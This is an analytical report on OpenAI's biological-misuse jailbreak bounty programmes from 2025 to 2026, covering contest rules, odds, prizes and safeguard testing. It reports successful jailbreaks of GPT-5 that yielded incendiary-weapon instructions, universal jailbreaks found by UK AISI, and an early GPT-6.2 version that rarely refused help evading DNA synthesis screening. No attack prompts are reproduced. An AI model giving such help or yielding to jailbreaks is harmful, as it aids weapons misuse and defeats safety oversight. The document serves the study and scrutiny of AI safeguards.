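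At least three groups said publicly that they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The security companies NeuralTrust and Tenable said they had obtained instructions for making an incendiary weapon. Another company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without added safety instructions and 57.1% with basic ones. An OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said the company was continually improving its safeguards against jailbreaks.

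These attacks did not test the full biological system. The examples that NeuralTrust and Tenable gave were not about biology, so the topic classifier would not normally have sent them to the generation monitor. They do show that the model's own training was easier to defeat than OpenAI's tests suggested, in which gpt-5-thinking had resisted at least 99.5% of known jailbreaks in every category. Microsoft's red team had similarly found before the release that simple, generic jailbreaks rarely worked, but longer attacks tailored to the model occasionally did.

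### Where the safeguards stood in late 2026

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as GPT-5's. In 2026 OpenAI still layered model refusals, system-level classifiers and later detection of misuse, and had worked on making the safeguards take account of a user's other conversations.

The models behind those safeguards had become much more capable. On SecureBio's virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored about 41% in 2025, compared with about 22% for experts. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored about 61% on the questions it answered.

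OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the new model High in biology. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights one reason to think the risk is no higher. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards, and found it weak at combining known concepts into new ones.

Progress on refusals has been uneven. In July 2026, OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 family's safeguards its "most robust yet" in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). But in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio found that the flagship version refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts, so it rarely obstructed ordinary science. While developing GPT-6.2, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted what the models would refuse. It admitted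 the decline plainly, without singling out biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the admission but thought the adjustment was only a partial fix.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives the clearest recent example of one safeguard blocking requests that another let through. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get around DNA synthesis screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. In versions with the full production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout testing.

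SecureBio chose its own methods and published its own account, which partly answers Transformer's complaint about self-reporting. Its finding also shows that a model can stop refusing a request from one version to the next without any change that an ordinary user would notice. SecureBio wanted the model's own refusals to stay strong because jailbreaks might get past the classifiers and OpenAI might turn the classifiers off for trusted customers, as it has already done with real-time blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

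## The bug bounty: rules, results and later rounds

UK AISI had beaten every layer of GPT-5's safeguards before the model came out, and OpenAI accepted that others might too. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had already acknowledged that someone might discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk "sufficiently minimized" for three main reasons. Such a jailbreak would be hard to find, people who went looking for dangerous material might lose their accounts or be reported to the police, and OpenAI expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and respond to them through its bug bounty and a "rapid remediation" programme. OpenAI repeated this argument almost word for word for GPT-5.

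The bounty was therefore part of OpenAI's case for releasing both models. But it can only reveal jailbreaks that somebody is willing to report. A person planning an attack would keep a working jailbreak secret, so OpenAI would have to spot it in that person's conversations unless an honest researcher found and reported the same weakness in time.

The GPT-5 contest also left a gap, because testing began 40 days after the model's release. The ChatGPT agent contest may have covered some of that gap, since it started before GPT-5 came out and the two models used the same filters, but its rules applied only to ChatGPT agent.

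### How OpenAI handles a reported jailbreak

The ChatGPT agent card describes the rapid remediation protocol, which OpenAI also used for GPT-5. It works roughly like this:

1. **Collecting reports.** OpenAI takes submissions from the bounty, watches social media and other outside sites, and looks for jailbreaks among its users' biological queries.
2. **Checking them.** A remediation team assesses each one. It may try to reproduce the jailbreak and confirm that OpenAI's systems missed it.
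3. **Fixing the gap.** The team may patch the automated systems, update the content policy and safety tests, and work out whether the model itself needs retraining.
4. **Reviewing the fixes.** The team holds routine safety reviews of the vulnerabilities it has found and what it did about them.

OpenAI can patch a monitor without retraining the main model, so the first fix should be fairly quick. But it set no public deadline for any of these steps. If an attack takes weeks or months, as OpenAI expects, a patch within a few days would cut off most of the model's help, but one that took a month might come too late.

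A patch may also stop one attack without removing the weakness behind it. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block these jailbreaks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Those results concerned cybersecurity, and the biological safeguards may be easier or harder to repair.

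### The GPT-5 contest

Anyone with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk could apply for the GPT-5 contest. Applicants had to give their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from its list of trusted biological red teamers. Participants needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI then admitted them to the contest's platform.

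OpenAI challenged participants to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, so participants could not use earlier messages to make the model less likely to refuse, and it had to work "without prompting moderation".

OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person or team to clear all ten questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to clear all ten with several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. The application page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), listed possible awards from $0 to $25,000.

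The July contest for ChatGPT agent offered the same prizes for the same number of questions and imposed the same secrecy, but its rules did not mention moderation. Read literally, they would have let a participant win by getting ten answers even if the attempt triggered moderation. The GPT-5 rule fits OpenAI's safety argument better, because the company relies on moderation to find and ban attackers. But it also makes the lack of a winner less reassuring, because a prompt that extracted several dangerous answers before triggering moderation would not count as a full success, even though the user might already have read them.

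The $25,000 prize was for a single prompt that people with no skill at jailbreaking could copy, which is a good reason to pay more for it. But a capable attacker doesn't need to stick to one prompt, so the $10,000 category, which allowed several, may be closer to the actual danger from such an attacker.

The entry requirements probably kept out some good testers, since skilled jailbreakers who have only done it as a hobby may struggle to show an affiliation or a formal track record. But OpenAI had a strong reason to be selective, because participants would see its test questions and, if they succeeded, potentially hazardous answers.

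OpenAI could reduce this problem by also paying people outside the private contest who report biological jailbreaks they found on their own, without showing them the questions. Its public safety bounty might pay for a serious one but does not guarantee it. When OpenAI (2026) launched that programme in March, it excluded jailbreaks and directed researchers to its occasional private campaigns. It said it might reward other flaws case by case if they led directly to harm and had a clear fix.

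### The odds of clearing every question

A prompt can work most of the time and still fail a contest that requires ten successes. As an illustration, suppose a prompt has the same chance of working on each question, independently of the others. Its chance of working on all ten is then the single-question chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance on each question | Chance of clearing ten | Chance of clearing five |
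|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 33% |

Retries raise these figures. The weaker prompt's chance of at least one perfect run rises from 11% to 20% with two runs through all ten questions, and its chance of answering all ten rises to 66% with two tries at each question. OpenAI did not specify in its published rules how many attempts participants had. The ban on triggering moderation may have limited retries in practice, since a failed attempt could be flagged.

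The questions are also unlikely to be equally hard. OpenAI called the contest a "ten-level" challenge, and in the ChatGPT agent card it described a "ladder" of steps. A prompt with a 90% chance on every question has a 35% chance of clearing all ten. If its chance is instead 98% on nine questions and 18% on the last, the average is still 90%, but its chance of clearing all ten falls to 15%.

Successes may also be correlated, which would raise the odds of clearing the whole set. A prompt that gets one dangerous answer past the monitor may well get the others past it too. In the extreme case, a prompt with a 0.9 chance of working would succeed on every question or on none, and so would clear the set 90% of the time.

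The contest is hard to win, which makes it a rather lenient test of the safeguards. A prompt that worked on eight of the ten questions would usually miss the main prize, but it could be very useful to an attacker who was free to rephrase the other two.

### What OpenAI has reported

No published winner, payout or number of submissions has turned up for any round, although OpenAI or a participant may have mentioned one somewhere. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of a new version of the bounty gives no results from earlier rounds. OpenAI also published an account of GPT-5.6's safeguards that day, which covers automated attacks, private red teams and UK AISI but does not mention the bounty.

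This silence does not show that the safeguards held. The non-disclosure agreement would stop a winner from announcing the result, and OpenAI never promised to announce it either. Even if nobody won, few people might have taken part, or most might have given up early. Some may also have found serious partial jailbreaks that did not qualify for the main prize.

OpenAI's silence also doesn't show that the safeguards failed and the company covered it up. If the contest was uneventful, OpenAI might have seen little to report. If somebody did win, OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before anyone could misuse it, which is what the bounty was for.

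In the GPT-5.5 round, which began in April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It doubled the reward on 9 July, with 18 days of testing left, which weakly suggests that nobody had yet claimed the prize. But the July announcement no longer restricted the reward to the first success, so OpenAI may have been inviting further jailbreaks after an earlier win.

OpenAI has good reason to keep the prompts secret. A published jailbreak could work until OpenAI finished patching it, and might work on other companies' models for longer. The answers could also be hazardous. These reasons apply much less to basic figures, such as how many people took part, how long they spent, how many questions they cleared and how quickly OpenAI fixed the problems.

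OpenAI published figures of this kind from its tests before GPT-5's release, including how many possible jailbreaks the biologists reported and how long they worked. Publishing similar totals from the bounty seems no more dangerous. Secrecy does little to limit the bounty's use for finding weaknesses, since OpenAI can fix a jailbreak without disclosing it. But one of OpenAI's three reasons for accepting the risk is that jailbreaks are hard to find, and outsiders cannot use the contest as evidence for that without results.

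Anthropic was more open about its 2025 contests for Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers. It published the outcomes, including that some participants in a public demonstration had got through every level. The demonstration was a temporary research system, whereas OpenAI was testing products already in use, so the comparison is not exact. Still, Anthropic showed that a developer can publish its defences' failures as well as their success rate.

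### The 2026 rounds

OpenAI opened the next known round on 23 April 2026, the day it released GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge from ten questions to five and described them as biological, without mentioning chemistry. The top prize was still $25,000, but OpenAI no longer listed a separate prize for using several prompts. The contest covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent, so a jailbreak that worked only in ordinary ChatGPT would not qualify.

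The German technology news site heise reported in *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* that testing ran from 28 April to 27 July. This time, participants could start five days after the model's release. OpenAI accepted applications until 22 June and kept considering unsuccessful applicants for later groups.

Other conditions changed along with the drop from ten questions to five, so the challenge was not necessarily easier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that expert red teamers could make the model itself fail with sustained effort. By release, the full set of safeguards blocked every serious biological jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those tests. A participant would therefore probably have needed a new attack or a new variation on an old one.

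On 9 July, OpenAI turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme now accepts applications on a rolling basis, and people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round did not need to apply again.

| Round | Model tested | Questions | Prize for one universal prompt | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 | From 29 July 2025 |
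| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, without prompting moderation | $25,000 | From 16 September 2025 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, without prompting moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 |
| Standing programme | GPT-5.6 at first | A preset challenge; number not announced | $50,000 | From July 2026, with no end date |

A standing programme could close the kind of gap OpenAI left after releasing GPT-5, because approved researchers can start on a new model without waiting for another round of applications. OpenAI said the programme would cover its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards, but it would tell participants if the scope changed. It has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and no public notice has been found confirming that either is included.

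A jailbreak for GPT-5.6 may not work on its successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the models, without their outer safeguards, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-6 Astra refused to give unsafe help in 97.3% of the high-risk biology cases, compared with 5.8% for the flagship version of GPT-5.6. The comparison favors the newer model because attacking models had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Even so, a contest limited to GPT-5.6 would reveal fairly little about the model that most needed testing.

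### Whether $50,000 is enough

The larger prize for a universal biological jailbreak is more than OpenAI pays for most critical security flaws, but well below its highest payments. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that an exceptional critical flaw could earn a base award of $100,000 and up to $172,000 in total. The base award for other critical flaws in core products could be up to $30,000.

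There is a reasonable case for that ranking. A security flaw may let an attacker steal data from many customers at once, while someone with a biological jailbreak still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. OpenAI also pays professional red teams separately, so it does not rely on the prize alone to attract experts.

But the prize looks small given how important OpenAI considers the problem. In both 2025 system cards, it called preventing universal jailbreaks "the core area of focus" of its work against biological misuse. Participants also risk finding nothing. A hypothetical participant who spends 100 hours on the challenge and has a one-in-ten chance of winning $50,000 would earn an average of $50 an hour, but would most likely earn nothing. A public success might bring a researcher reputation or clients, but the non-disclosure agreement removes much of that benefit. This gives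 OpenAI a stronger reason to pay more if it wants to keep the secrecy.

### How much the bounty adds now

OpenAI now searches for jailbreaks on a scale that a small private contest could hardly match. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It also gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to attack the safeguards. These testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers labelled an attempt, which would help them find weaknesses faster than people using the ordinary product.

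Bounty participants can still find attacks that OpenAI's own tools and regular contractors miss, because they have different habits and, in the 2025 contests, worked on models that OpenAI had already released. The bounty is therefore a useful supplement to the larger testing programme, although OpenAI has not published results showing how often participants find something new.

OpenAI has also become more candid about what this testing can achieve. In 2025 it acknowledged a risk that unknown universal jailbreaks would emerge. In the GPT-5.6 card it wrote that, in all likelihood, some "will exist for any model", and that it aimed to make them take considerable time and effort to find. A prize for the first full success does not measure that effort well. The hours spent on each attempt, successful or not, would be more informative, and OpenAI could publish them without describing the attack.

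In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks and would use a round-the-clock response team to investigate new ones. It was writing mainly about cybersecurity, but if it extended the ratings to biology, it could report how serious the bounty's findings were while keeping the prompts secret.
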